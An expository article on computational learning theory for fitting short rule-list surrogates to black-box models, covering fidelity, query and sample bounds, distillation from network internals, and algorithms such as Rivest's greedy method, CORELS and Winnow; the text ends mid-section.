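# How many queries it takes to learn a short rule list that mimics a black-box model

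## Rule lists, queries and fidelity

A rule list is a classifier made of if-then rules in a fixed order, with a default output for inputs that no rule covers. People can read a short rule list from top to bottom, but they can't read a neural network or a few hundred voting decision trees that way. Analysts therefore sometimes fit a short rule list to the outputs of such a model to get a rough picture of how it behaves. The fitted list is called a surrogate, and the trained model is a black box, which the analyst can run on any input but cannot look inside. Each run on one input is a query. Queries take time and often cost money, so it matters how many a good surrogate needs. Much of the answer comes from computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computing a learning task needs.

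Suppose a lender uses a trained model to approve or refuse loan applications, and an analyst has fitted this list to it:

1. If the applicant has an unpaid default, output no.
2. Else if the applicant owns a home outright, output yes.
3. Else if the applicant started the current job less than a year ago, output no.
4. Else if debt payments take more than 40% of income, output no.
5. Else if the applicant has banked with the lender for at least five years, output yes.

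Otherwise, output no.

One applicant has no default, rents a flat, has been in the same job for three years, and has debt payments at 25% of income and a seven-year-old account. Rules 1 to 4 do not apply, but rule 5 does, so the output is yes. A second applicant owns a home outright but has an unpaid default. Rule 1 applies, so the output is no and the later rules are ignored, although rule 2 on its own would have given a yes. Swapping the first two rules would change this applicant's output to yes.

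### Exact definitions

Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, introduced rule lists under the name "decision list", which learning theorists still use. An attribute is a yes/no property of the input. A decision list is a sequence of pairs (f₁, v₁), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ), where each condition f tests whether certain attributes are present or absent, each v is an output (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the last condition is always true. Given an input x, the list outputs the vⱼ paired with the first condition fⱼ that x satisfies, with the last pair as the default. The survey by Vidal and Ferry (2026), *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, still describes the same if, else-if, else format.

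The length k of a list is the number of rules before the default, and its width w is the largest number of attributes that any one rule tests. The loan list has length 5 and width 1. If rule 1 read "unpaid default and no guarantor", the width would be 2. The meaning of k varies in the literature. Rivest uses it for width, while Klivans and Servedio, in *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms*, use it for the length of a list whose rules test one attribute each.

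Wider rule lists can express more functions. Rivest showed that a list of width w can reproduce any decision tree of depth w. The list has one rule for each leaf that outputs yes, each rule tests the attributes on the path to its leaf, and the default output is no. He also proved that such lists express strictly more than the two standard families of and/or formulas under the same limit on clause size. *Research Note on Decision Lists* (Kohavi and Benson, 1993) gives a counterexample to one claim in that proof and proves a stronger theorem that implies Rivest's result.

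A list of width 1 is also a special case of a halfspace, a model that outputs yes when a weighted sum of attributes passes a threshold. In a halfspace equivalent to the loan list, the five conditions have weights −16, +8, −4, −2 and +1, the default adds −0.5, and the output is yes when the total is positive. Each weight is larger in size than all the later ones combined, so the first rule that applies decides the sign. The largest weight doubles with every extra rule. Klivans and Servedio note that the weights grow exponentially in k, which matters for learning algorithms that work with weighted sums.

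### Fidelity is not accuracy

Let f be the black-box model, S the surrogate and D a probability distribution over inputs. The fidelity of S is the probability that S(x) = f(x) when x is drawn from D, and the disagreement ε is 1 minus the fidelity. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) gives both this definition and an older one, which counts agreements on a fixed set of examples. Fidelity depends on D, so a list with 95% fidelity on last year's applicants may have a very different fidelity on applicants from another country.

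Accuracy is the share of outputs that match the true labels, which here record whether the borrower repaid. Suppose the lender knows the outcome of 1,000 past loans, the model is right on 900 of them, and the surrogate agrees with the model on 950. Because there are only two possible outputs, exactly one of the two is right whenever they disagree. The surrogate's accuracy is therefore 85% if all 50 disagreements fall on loans the model got right, and 95% if they all fall on the model's mistakes. In the second case, the surrogate predicts repayment better than the model, whose accuracy is 90%.

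The second surrogate is worse for finding the model's mistakes, though, because it leaves out half of the 100. A list that matched the true labels perfectly would leave out all of them and have a fidelity of 90%. Ozaki and colleagues therefore treat fidelity as the relevant measure when the goal is to approximate a model rather than the ground truth.

### What the learner may ask of the model

The weakest form of access is the labelled sample, which is an input drawn at random from the input distribution, together with the model's output on it. An auditor who gets only a log of past decisions has this kind of access. So does the learner in the basic version of the standard theory, which Servedio (2025) surveys in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*.

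A query the learner chooses gives more information than a random sample. The learner constructs an input and runs the model on it. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, calls this a membership query because the output shows whether the input belongs to an unknown set (for a yes/no model, the set of inputs with output yes). For example, an analyst can take one refused applicant, delete the unpaid default, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. If the output changes, the default record matters for that applicant. Random samples over many attributes will hardly ever contain two applicants who differ only in that record. Klivans and Servedio note that, in general, membership queries help a learner identify the relevant attributes.

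Anyone who has the model file can also read the weights. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) assumes that the learner has the whole source model and that only the input distribution is unknown. Under this assumption, the task is never harder than learning from labelled samples, and it can be far easier. When the simpler class can match every source model to arbitrary accuracy, the number of samples that suffices depends only on the accuracy and confidence the learner wants, not on the size of either class. This result does not come with a fast algorithm. The paper does give a fast algorithm for extracting decision trees from neural networks, under the further assumption that the intermediate steps of the tree appear as linear functions of the network's internal activations.

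Surrogate learners can normally choose their queries, because a trained model is a program that will run on whatever input they give it. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) also gave his learner an oracle that answers questions about chosen inputs, alongside random examples, but he imagined that the oracle might be a human expert or a database of past observations. Angluin pointed out that a system learning from X-rays of possible tumours would struggle to generate a realistic X-ray with exactly the features it wants the expert to judge. Later theorists made random examples the default and treated queries as an optional addition. Many of the best-known bounds are therefore pessimistic for surrogate learners, because those bounds do not make use of queries.

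A learner that can choose its queries can also get random labelled examples, the weaker form of access, by picking inputs at random from a stock of realistic ones and running the model on them. Ozaki and colleagues describe building a training set this way, and they extract decision trees from BERT-family language models to study gender bias in occupations. Each labelled example takes one run of the model, as a chosen query does, so both count against the query budget.

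### Three goals with different prices

Query complexity is the number of queries a learner needs to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a surrogate whose disagreement with the model is at most ε. Servedio explains that ε allows for rare "corner cases", which a learner might have to check every possible input to rule out, while δ allows for an unlucky sample that misrepresents the distribution. Rivest stresses that the guarantee assumes the training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Rivest also distinguishes the number of examples from computing time, calling an algorithm economical if it needs few examples and efficient if it needs little computing, and an algorithm can easily be one without the other.

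The most demanding goal is exact equivalence, meaning S(x) = f(x) for every possible input. High fidelity requires only that the two disagree with probability at most ε under the input distribution. Both can be impossible, since the model may not be a short rule list. The sensible goal is then a list with disagreement at most *opt* + ε, where *opt* is the disagreement of the best list of the allowed length. When *opt* is 0, some allowed list agrees with the model everywhere, and this goal is the same as high fidelity. This is the exact-fit case, which theorists call the realizable case. Learning without assuming an exact fit is called agnostic learning. Suppose the best five-rule list disagrees with the loan model on 12% of applicants. Then no number of queries will produce a five-rule list with 95% fidelity, and a learner with ε = 0.05 meets its goal at 83%.

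Much of the older work on queries aims at exact equivalence and relies on a second kind of query, the equivalence query. The learner submits a whole hypothesis and receives either a confirmation or an input on which the hypothesis is wrong. Answering such a query for a black-box model would require running the model on every input. Angluin's substitute is to test the hypothesis on random inputs and accept it if no disagreement turns up. This achieves high fidelity but does not guarantee exact equivalence.

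### Why exact equivalence can cost so much more

Suppose a model depends on k on/off attributes and outputs yes for exactly one of their 2^k patterns. The learner knows which attributes matter but not which pattern gives yes. The pattern must be unknown, because a learner who knew that yes required all k attributes to be on could get a yes with one query. The model is itself a rule list of length k and width 1, in which each rule outputs no if one attribute differs from the pattern, and the default is yes. This is therefore the exact-fit case, made easier because the learner already knows the relevant attributes.

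Angluin's worst-case argument imagines an adversary who has not chosen a pattern in advance. The adversary answers no to every query, which rules out only the pattern the learner just tried. The learner cannot tell which pattern is right until only one remains, which takes 2^k − 1 queries. Trying the patterns in random order takes about half that many on average, which is still exponential in k. Valiant had met the same obstacle. If only one input gives yes, finding it takes an exponential search or a stronger oracle, so he insisted that the learner receive some typical positive examples.

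The surrogate "always no" is a default with no rules above it, and learning it requires no queries. On uniform inputs, where every pattern is equally likely, it is wrong on one pattern in 2^k, so its fidelity is 1 − 2^−k.

| k | Queries for exact equivalence, worst case | Fidelity of "always no" on uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 96.9% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 99.9999% |

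The gap does not depend on uniform inputs. Under any distribution, the learner can run the model on 60 random inputs. If the model outputs yes on one of them, that input reveals the pattern, and the learner can reproduce the model exactly. Otherwise, the learner outputs "always no". It falls short of 95% fidelity only if the probability of a yes is above 5% and all 60 draws miss it, which happens with probability at most 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Sixty queries are therefore enough for ε = δ = 0.05, whether k is 5 or 500.

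At k = 5, the empty list already meets a 95% fidelity target but misses all of the model's approvals, which may be what the analyst cares about.

### The running example, and where attributes come from

As a running example, take a yes/no model over n = 1,000 attributes. The surrogate is a list of k = 5 rules that test one attribute each, with a target fidelity of 95% (ε = 0.05) and a 5% chance of failure (δ = 0.05). There are 2^1000 possible inputs, or about 10^301, which is too many to check. But any given list uses at most five attributes, and naming five takes only about 50 bits. Attribute-efficient learning aims to exploit this by using a number of examples polynomial in k and log n, with a running time polynomial in n. Klivans and Servedio motivate it with the example of learning a new word from text. The word's definition may use a dozen words from a lexicon of 100,000, and the number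 of examples a learner needs should be closer to a dozen than to 100,000.

Real inputs rarely arrive as yes/no attributes. Numbers are usually converted into them with a set of thresholds. Ozaki and colleagues define the tests in their trees as comparisons of a feature with a value, such as "income ≤ 30,000". Fifty numeric fields with 20 thresholds each make 1,000 attributes, the n of the running example. For text, each attribute can record whether a given word occurs. Attributes built this way can depend on one another. For example, an applicant whose income is below 30,000 must also have an income below 40,000. A learner that constructs queries has to respect these dependencies, or it will send the model inputs unlike real data.

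The choice of attributes fixes n and also limits fidelity. Rivest assumes that the attributes suffice to define the concept precisely. A surrogate learner can't assume this, because every rule list gives the same output for two inputs with identical attributes, even if the model treats them differently. Suppose the model approves only applicants with an income of 35,000 or more, and the nearest thresholds among the attributes are 30,000 and 40,000. If 10% of applicants fall between those thresholds, half on each side of 35,000, and their other attributes don't indicate which side they are on, then every rule list over these attributes disagrees with the model on at least 5% of all applicants. Adding a threshold at 35,000 would remove this error, but it would increase n and require knowing where to put the threshold.

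## How many labelled inputs are enough

The simplest way to fit a surrogate is to draw inputs at random, run the black-box model on each one, and choose the rule list that best matches the outputs. The number of labelled inputs needed depends mostly on the target fidelity and the number of candidate lists.

### Counting the lists

A rule of width 1 tests for the presence or absence of one of n attributes and outputs yes or no, so there are 4n possible rules. A list has k rules in order, plus one of two defaults, so there are at most 2(4n)^k lists of length k. The count also covers shorter lists, because an analyst can pad a short list by repeating a rule, and the repeat has no effect.

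In the running example, this comes to 2 × 4,000^5, or about 2 × 10^18 lists. The number of different classifiers is smaller, since swapping two neighbouring rules with the same output changes nothing. The overcount does little harm, because the sample bounds depend only on the logarithm. If H is the set of allowed lists and |H| its size, then

ln|H| ≤ ln 2 + k ln(4n) ≈ 42.2.

A 61-bit number is enough to identify any list. Klivans and Servedio give the same growth rate, O(k log n), for the description length of a list.

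### When some list fits exactly

In the exact-fit case, the learner draws m labelled samples and outputs any list that agrees with the model on all of them. At least one such list exists. The learner may output a bad list, meaning one with disagreement above ε, if that list agrees with the model on all m samples by luck.

A given bad list agrees with the model on one random input with probability below 1 − ε. It agrees on all m inputs with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad lists, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

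m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is (42.2 + 3.0)/0.05, or 904 labelled samples. Each bad list has about a 2 in 10^20 chance of matching all of them, and summing that chance over 2 × 10^18 lists gives just under 5%.

This argument also holds when the model is not a rule list. The exact-fit assumption only ensures that a list with no mismatches exists. If an analyst draws 904 samples from another kind of model and finds a five-rule list that matches them all, the same guarantee of 95% fidelity applies.

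In practice, the best list usually mismatches a few samples, and Ozaki and colleagues extend the argument to cover this case. In the running example, their formula gives about 1,700 samples if the analyst will accept a list with up to ten mismatches. Calculating directly from the binomial distribution reduces this to about 1,430. The formula is less reliable for very few mismatches, because one step of the proof replaces the sample size with a smaller quantity. For a single mismatch, it gives 938 samples, but the direct calculation requires about 960. By either method, a model that is almost a short list requires few more samples than one that is exactly a short list.

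### When no list fits exactly

If every rule list disagrees with the model on a substantial share of inputs, the learner can only choose the list with the fewest disagreements on the sample and aim for a disagreement rate of at most *opt* + ε, where *opt* is the lowest rate any list achieves.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from the true average. For a single list, the mismatch rate on m samples differs from the true disagreement by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2). The probability that this happens to any list in H is at most |H| times as large. If it happens to none, the chosen list is at most ε/2 worse than it looks, and the best list is at most ε/2 better than it looks. The chosen list has no more mismatches on the sample than the best one, so its true disagreement is at most *opt* + ε. Solving for m gives

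m ≥ 2(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / ε².

In the running example, this is about 37,000 labelled samples, roughly 40 times the exact-fit figure. The guarantee is also weaker, only that the learned list comes within five percentage points of the best list.

When no list fits the model exactly, the budget grows with 1/ε² because even the best list has mismatches, so the learner has to compare mismatch rates. When an exact fit exists, the learner can discard a list after one mismatch. A list with 5% disagreement produces at least one mismatch in 59 samples with probability 95%, and a list with 2.5% disagreement does so in 119, so halving ε roughly doubles the number of samples needed.

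Suppose a model outputs yes when exactly one of two independent attributes, A and B, is present, and the surrogate may have only one rule. The list "if A, yes; otherwise no" is wrong exactly when B is present, and the same list for B is wrong exactly when A is present. If 45% of inputs have A and 40% have B, the list that tests A has an error rate five percentage points lower. Picking it with 95% confidence takes about 530 random inputs. If 42.5% of inputs have B instead, the gap is half as large, and picking the better list takes about 2,100. Random error in a measured rate shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the gap quadruples the number of inputs needed.

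The model in this example is deterministic, so noisy outputs cannot be the cause of the 1/ε² dependence. Agnostic learning theory does allow for noise. The lecture notes *ERM, Finite Classes and the Uniform Convergence Property* define its goal for inputs and labels drawn together from an arbitrary distribution. Even without noise, the dependence remains when the lists fit the model poorly.

A better analysis can't remove the 1/ε² factor for labelled samples in general either. Boix-Adserà restates a classical result in terms of the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which a class of models can produce every combination of outputs. For small ε and δ, agnostic learning requires at least a constant times (VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε² samples, and a larger constant times the same expression is enough. For five-rule lists over 1,000 attributes, the VC dimension is at most 60, because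 there are 2 × 10^18 lists, fewer than the 2^61 possible output patterns on 61 inputs.

### What makes the budget grow

The table changes one quantity at a time from the running example. Allowing rules of width 2 raises the number of possible conditions from 2n to 2n², including those that test only one attribute.

| Change | ln\|H\| | Exact-fit samples | Agnostic samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (n = 1,000, k = 5, ε = δ = 0.05) | 42.2 | 904 | 36,700 |
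| Double n to 2,000 | 45.6 | 973 | 39,500 |
| Raise n to 1,000,000 | 76.7 | 1,594 | 64,300 |
| Double k to 10 | 83.6 | 1,733 | 69,900 |
| Allow rules of width 2 | 76.7 | 1,594 | 64,300 |
| Halve ε to 0.025 | 42.2 | 1,807 | 146,700 |
| Lower δ to 0.001 | 42.2 | 982 | 39,800 |

Since n enters only through its logarithm, doubling it adds 5 ln 2, or about 3.5, to ln|H|, which requires 69 more samples in the exact-fit case. An analyst who suspects that the thresholds for income or age are too coarse can therefore double their number with few extra samples. With 1,000 attributes, allowing a second attribute in each rule requires exactly as many extra samples as increasing the number of attributes to a million, because the number of possible rules is the same.

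List length matters more, since ln|H| grows almost in proportion to k. Tightening ε when no list fits the model exactly adds the most samples of any change in the table. In this agnostic case, going from five rules to ten roughly doubles the number of samples needed, while halving ε quadruples it. An analyst with a fixed number of samples may therefore do better to allow longer lists, which may lower *opt*, than to keep lists short and use the samples to get closer to the best of them.

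These figures count labelled inputs, not computing time. They assume that someone can find the list that best fits the sample. In the running example, checking every possible list at a billion per second would take about 65 years. Klivans and Servedio describe a brute-force method that learns from O(k log n) examples, but its running time is n^O(k). Fitting a list is harder still when no list matches the sample exactly.

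### A minimum from information

The bounds so far give a sufficient number of samples. An information-theoretic argument gives a lower bound on the number of labelled inputs needed by any learner that must name the relevant attributes, even one that chooses its own queries.

There are about 8.25 × 10^12 ways to choose five attributes out of 1,000. Running a yes/no model q times can produce at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and a learner that always names the right five needs a different sequence for each possible set. Since 2^42 is about 4.4 × 10^12 and 2^43 is about 8.8 × 10^12, the learner needs at least 43 answers. Allowing a 5% chance of failure doesn't lower this minimum. The earlier figure of about 50 bits is higher because it also counts the order of the five attributes.

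High fidelity may require fewer answers, because a learner can sometimes leave out an attribute. On uniform inputs, a fifth rule that tests a new attribute applies to only one in 32 of all inputs, because it is used only when the first four rules don't apply. Deleting it leaves a fidelity of at least 96.9%, above the 95% target.

The minimum of 43 is far below the exact-fit bound of 904 samples. A random sample also returns one answer, but the learner often gains little information from it. If the model refuses 95% of applicants, for example, most answers are predictable refusals. A learner that chooses its inputs can look for ones whose answers are harder to predict.

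### Reading the weights instead

Boix-Adserà calls learning with access to the weights PAC-distillation, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A source class contains the possible trained models, and a target class contains the simpler ones. For every source model and every input distribution D, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a target model whose disagreement with the source model is at most ε.

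Perfect distillation is possible when an algorithm can reach any desired accuracy for every source model, given enough inputs. In that case, ln(1/δ)/ε inputs are enough, which is 60 for ε = δ = 0.05, regardless of n and k. In the proof, the possible inputs form a growing sequence of finite sets, and for each set some target model agrees with the source model on all of it. The algorithm draws 60 inputs, finds the first set that contains them all, and outputs a target model that agrees with the source model on that set. It uses the inputs only to choose the set. The algorithm fails only if the set leaves out more than 5% of the distribution and all 60 draws miss that part, which has a probability of less than 5%.

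If the number of possible inputs is finite, even those 60 are unnecessary. Boix-Adserà shows that perfect distillation then requires every source model to agree with some target model on every input, so the algorithm can output that target model without any information about D. This applies to the running example, which has 2^1000 possible inputs, if every source model is a five-rule list.

PAC-distillation's sample count includes only draws from D, not runs of the model, so a method that needs no samples can still need queries. For example, if a network depends on only k attributes, as every list of k one-attribute rules does, a method by Bshouty and Costa that Boix-Adserà cites recovers the function with no samples, but it runs the network on the order of k log n + 2^k log(1/δ) times.

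The saving can disappear when no target model matches the source model. In an extreme example from Boix-Adserà, the source model always outputs 0. The inputs come in pairs, and every target model wrongly outputs 1 on exactly one member of each pair. The best target model makes its mistakes on the rarer members. Even an algorithm that knows everything about the source model has to learn which member of each pair is rarer, and the number of samples it needs grows with the number of pairs divided by ε². The one-rule surrogate for "exactly one of A and B" presents the same difficulty on a small scale, because reading the weights reveals the formula but not whether A or B is more common.

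The missing information is about the inputs rather than the model, so an analyst with a large archive of realistic inputs may already have it. The learner can also ignore the weights, so 37,000 samples are still enough for five-rule lists.

The classes determine how far knowing the weights can reduce the number below that figure. The algorithm can ignore any target model that makes all the mistakes of another target model and some additional ones. Boix-Adserà proves a smaller sample bound from the VC dimension of the remaining models, but this bound can be much larger than the number needed. Chen and Rakhlin pointed out to Boix-Adserà that the problem is equivalent to an older one for which no measure like the VC dimension can determine the number needed in general.

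### Extracting a tree from the activations

Boix-Adserà's fast extraction algorithm produces decision trees. A list of five one-attribute rules is one such tree, with five tests along a single branch.

Each path that starts at the root of the tree corresponds to a condition, such as "no unpaid default and owns a home outright". The algorithm assumes that for every such condition, some weighted sum of the network's internal activations equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, and that the weights are not too large. This is a form of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that trained networks encode meaningful features as linear functions of their activations.

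The algorithm begins with the empty condition and adds one attribute at a time, requiring it to be either present or absent. For each candidate condition, it fits a weighted sum of the activations, called a linear probe, and measures the error. It extends only the candidates with low error. The limit on the size of the weights keeps the search manageable, because Boix-Adserà proves that a network can represent only a limited number of conditions in this way. The algorithm then measures how strongly each surviving condition correlates with the network's output. Finally, it assembles the tree with the highest fidelity using dynamic programming, which builds a large solution from the best smaller ones.

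The running time is polynomial in the number of attributes and the size of the tree, but for arbitrary input distributions it also grows exponentially with depth, though that factor is modest at depth 5. The number of samples grows only logarithmically with the number of attributes, as in the counting bounds.

Boix-Adserà tested a practical version of the algorithm that keeps a fixed number of the best conditions at each step. He used random trees over 100 attributes, with five trees at each depth from 2 to 5. He trained a separate network on each tree and then tried to recover the tree from the network.

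| Tree depth | Conditions kept per step | Share of inputs on which the extracted tree was correct, five trees | Share of possible conditions probed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 100% for all five | 1.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 74% to 88% | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% for all five | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 69% to 81% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 100% for four, 97% for one | 0.02% |

The search at depth 5, keeping 1,000 conditions, took about 540,000 probes. This is a measure of computation, not queries, because the activations from one run can be reused for every probe that uses the same input. The results support the linear assumption in a favourable setting, where each network had learned a small tree. They don't show what the method would produce for a credit model or a language model that is not close to any small tree.

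Later work also uses a network's internals to find the attributes that matter. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction* (2025) studies networks that have learned a parity function, whose output depends on whether an odd or even number of k particular attributes are present. After two-stage training, the network's first-layer weights are much larger on those k attributes than on the others. A smaller network can pick up this difference in its first training step and then learn the function from fewer samples. Parities are not short rule lists, and the result depends on how the larger network was trained, so it offers no direct guarantee for a rule-list surrogate.

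In *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, Le and Weber (2026) extend Boix-Adserà's method to networks that solve problems on graphs, such as whether a path connects two points. They assume each point holds one bit and a decision tree updates the bits over several rounds. Their algorithm needs only a polynomial number of samples, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of points. They describe it as efficient only when the graph size and the number of rounds are fixed and the trees are shallow.

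Their experiments, on graphs with six points, were less successful than Boix-Adserà's. With update trees of depth 2 and 3, the original network was 100% accurate, but the extracted models reached about 75% at depth 2 and 90% at depth 3. With deeper trees, the original networks reached 78% to 89% and the extracted models 63% to 69%. At depth 2, the widest search probed every candidate condition and still produced a model with 76% accuracy, so overlooking the right conditions can't explain the drop in accuracy.

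The evidence for the linear assumption was also mixed. The probes' average test error ranged from 0.06 to 0.33 with no limit on the size of the weights, and from 0.22 to 1.94 with a tight limit. If these are mean squared errors on outputs of 0 and 1, a probe with all its weights at zero would have an error of at most 1, so the highest figures must partly reflect poor training of the probes. The unrestricted probes had their largest errors at depth 3, where the extracted models were most accurate, so probe error was a poor guide to the accuracy of the extracted model in these experiments.

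## Finding a short list among many attributes

In the exact-fit case, a five-rule list that matches 904 labelled samples meets the running example's target. The counting argument that yields 904 does not show how to find such a list among about 2 × 10^18 candidates.

### Rivest's greedy algorithm

Rivest gave an efficient algorithm that builds the list from the top down. It looks for a test where the model gave the same output on every sample that passes. That test and output become the first rule. The algorithm then removes the samples the rule covers and repeats the search on the rest. If no such test exists at some step, no list of the allowed width fits all the samples.

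Whichever examples an early rule removes, some list still fits the rest, because a list that fits the whole sample also fits any part of it. But the choice of rule can make the list longer, as this small sample from a loan model shows.

| Applicant | Guarantor | Salaried | Income over 30,000 | Owns home | Account 5+ years | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | yes |
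| 2 | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | yes |
| 3 | – | – | – | ✓ | – | yes |
| 4 | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | yes |
| 5 | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | yes |
| 6 | – | – | – | – | ✓ | yes |
| 7 | – | – | – | – | – | no |

Suppose the algorithm tries the attributes from left to right. Both applicants with a guarantor got a yes, so the first rule is "if guarantor, yes", which removes applicants 1 and 4. Both salaried applicants got a yes, so the second rule removes 2 and 5. No remaining applicant has an income over 30,000, so the algorithm skips that attribute. Home ownership then covers applicant 3, the old account covers applicant 6, and applicant 7 gets the default, no. The result has four rules and fits the table perfectly, but the last two rules and the default would have been enough.

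Rivest suggests choosing the test that covers the most samples at each step. Here, the first choice is income, which covers four applicants. The algorithm must still add home ownership to cover applicant 3 and the old account to cover applicant 6, so it returns three rules. Deleting redundant rules afterwards would fix this list, but no fast clean-up can always reach the shortest list unless P = NP.

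Allowing more rules makes a surrogate harder to read and increases the number of samples needed for the same guarantee. An analyst who will accept up to 12 rules needs about 2,060 samples instead of 904. If the list can be any length, the same counting bound gives about 146,000 samples, because the list can then use all 1,000 attributes in any order.

### Searching for the shortest list

Rivest notes that finding the shortest consistent list is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can do it quickly for every sample unless P = NP. In *Lower Bounds on Learning Decision Lists and Trees*, Hancock, Jiang, Li and Tromp (1996) proved that, under a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a list within any constant factor of the shortest. For decision trees, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) proved in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*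 that learning a tree within any constant factor of the smallest size is NP-hard, even for a learner that can choose its queries to the model.

These results are for lists whose length can grow with the size of the problem. For a fixed length of five, exhaustive search takes polynomial time, and the learner can try sets of five attributes instead of whole lists, which reduces the number of candidates from 2 × 10^18 to 8.25 × 10^12. Trying sets is enough because a list of one-attribute rules never has to test the same attribute twice. After "if A, yes", every remaining input lacks A. Rivest's algorithm, restricted to the right five attributes, therefore returns at most five rules. At a million sets per second, one processor would finish in about 95 days and a hundred processors in about a day. There are 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten attributes, which would take one processor about eight billion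 years.

Branch-and-bound search avoids trying most candidates. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino et al., 2018) describes CORELS, the best-known example for rule lists. CORELS scores a list by its error rate on the sample plus a fixed penalty for each rule, and it builds lists from the top. Later rules can't undo the mistakes of earlier ones, so a partial list sets a minimum score for every list that begins with it. If that minimum is no lower than the score of the best complete list found so far, CORELS discards all of those lists. When the search ends, the best list found is provably optimal for that score.

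Angelino and colleagues report finding optimal lists for practical problems within seconds, including a three-rule list that predicts reoffending from age, sex and prior offences. That problem had roughly a hundred candidate conditions, while the running example has 2,000. The worst-case search time still grows exponentially with the length of the list, so a fast search on one dataset doesn't reliably predict a fast search on another.

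### Blum's problem

In 1990, Avrim Blum asked whether any algorithm can learn rule lists attribute-efficiently. He was studying learning with infinitely many attributes, where each example lists only the few that are present. Simple "and" and "or" rules were already learnable in that setting, and rule lists were a natural next step. Valiant raised the question again in 1998 as part of the larger question of how people learn from little data when most of what they perceive is irrelevant. According to Klivans and Servedio, the lack of progress led Valiant to suggest that models of cognition might do better with simpler classes of functions.

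Most work on the problem counts mistakes instead of samples. The learner sees inputs one at a time, predicts each output and is then told the correct one. Its mistake bound is the largest number of mistakes it can make on any sequence of inputs, however long. Standard conversions turn a mistake bound into a sample size of the same order, apart from factors that depend on ε and δ.

The table compares the main algorithms. Õ hides logarithmic factors, and in the last row d can be any whole number from about k^(1/3) to k.

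| Algorithm | Examples | Running time | Mistakes at n = 1,000, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivest / Littlestone | O(kn) | O(kn²) | 5,000 × unknown constant |
| Halving | O(k log n) | n^O(k) | at most 60 |
| Winnow | 2^O(k) log n | 2^O(k) n log n | about 1,000 × unknown constant |
| Klivans and Servedio | 2^Õ(k^(1/3)) log n | n^Õ(k^(1/3)) | no useful estimate |
| Servedio, Tan and Thaler | 2^O(√(k/d)) log n | about n^d per example | no useful estimate |

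Littlestone's online version of Rivest's algorithm shows how large a hidden constant can be. In one version, the learner starts with all 4,000 possible rules and both possible defaults on the top level. To predict, it uses any applicable rule from the highest level that has one, and it moves that rule down a level if the prediction is wrong. The first rule of the true list never moves, the second never falls below level 2, and so on. With five rules and a default, no rule falls more than six levels, so the learner makes at most about 24,000 mistakes, nearly five times kn.

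The halving algorithm keeps every list that agrees with the examples so far and predicts by majority vote. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the surviving lists, so starting from 2 × 10^18 lists, it makes at most 60 mistakes. But a direct implementation must track all those lists. Blum's problem is whether one algorithm can use few examples, as halving does, and little time, as Littlestone's method does.

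### How Winnow updates its weights

Littlestone's Winnow algorithm, from 1988, keeps a weight for each attribute and outputs yes when the weights of the attributes present in an input add up to a threshold or more. In a simple version, every weight starts at 1 and the threshold is n, the number of attributes. If Winnow wrongly outputs no, it doubles the weights of the attributes present. If it wrongly outputs yes, it halves them. The older perceptron algorithm adds to or subtracts from the weights instead.

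Multiplication lets a few relevant attributes stand out quickly. Suppose there are 1,000 attributes, and the model outputs yes whenever at least one of five particular attributes is present.

- Each wrong no doubles the weight of at least one relevant attribute. These weights never halve, because an input with a relevant attribute always has the output yes. After ten doublings, a weight is 1,024 and passes the threshold alone, so there are at most 50 wrong noes.
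- The weights start with a total of 1,000. Each wrong no adds less than 1,000 to the total, and each wrong yes removes at least 500. The total stays positive, so there are at most 101 wrong yeses.

Winnow therefore makes at most 151 mistakes in this case. With a million attributes, the same argument gives 301.

A rule list is harder for Winnow because its rules have an order. An early rule must outweigh all the later rules with the opposite output combined. If the outputs of five rules alternate yes, no, yes, no, yes, with a default of no, the weights +5, −3, +2, −1 and +1 are enough, with −0.5 for the default. Ignoring signs, each of the first three weights is the sum of the next two. These are Fibonacci numbers, which grow exponentially, though more slowly than the powers of two in the earlier loan example. The weights must grow exponentially for any list whose outputs alternate all the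 way down.

Winnow's mistake bound is O(W² log n), where W is the sum of the sizes of the weights. For the alternating list, W is 12, so at n = 1,000 the bound is about 1,000 with natural logarithms and the hidden constant set to 1. For an alternating list of 20 rules, W is 17,710 and the bound is about 2.2 billion, while kn is 20,000. At this n, Winnow therefore has the advantage only for short lists. Its advantage grows with n, because increasing n to a million would double Winnow's bounds but multiply kn by a thousand.

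### Smaller weights through products of attributes

Klivans and Servedio reduce the weights by letting Winnow use products of attributes as well as single ones. Write A = 1 if attribute A is present and A = 0 if it is absent, and likewise for B. The two rules "if A, no; else if B, yes" then correspond to the expression

−A + B − AB.

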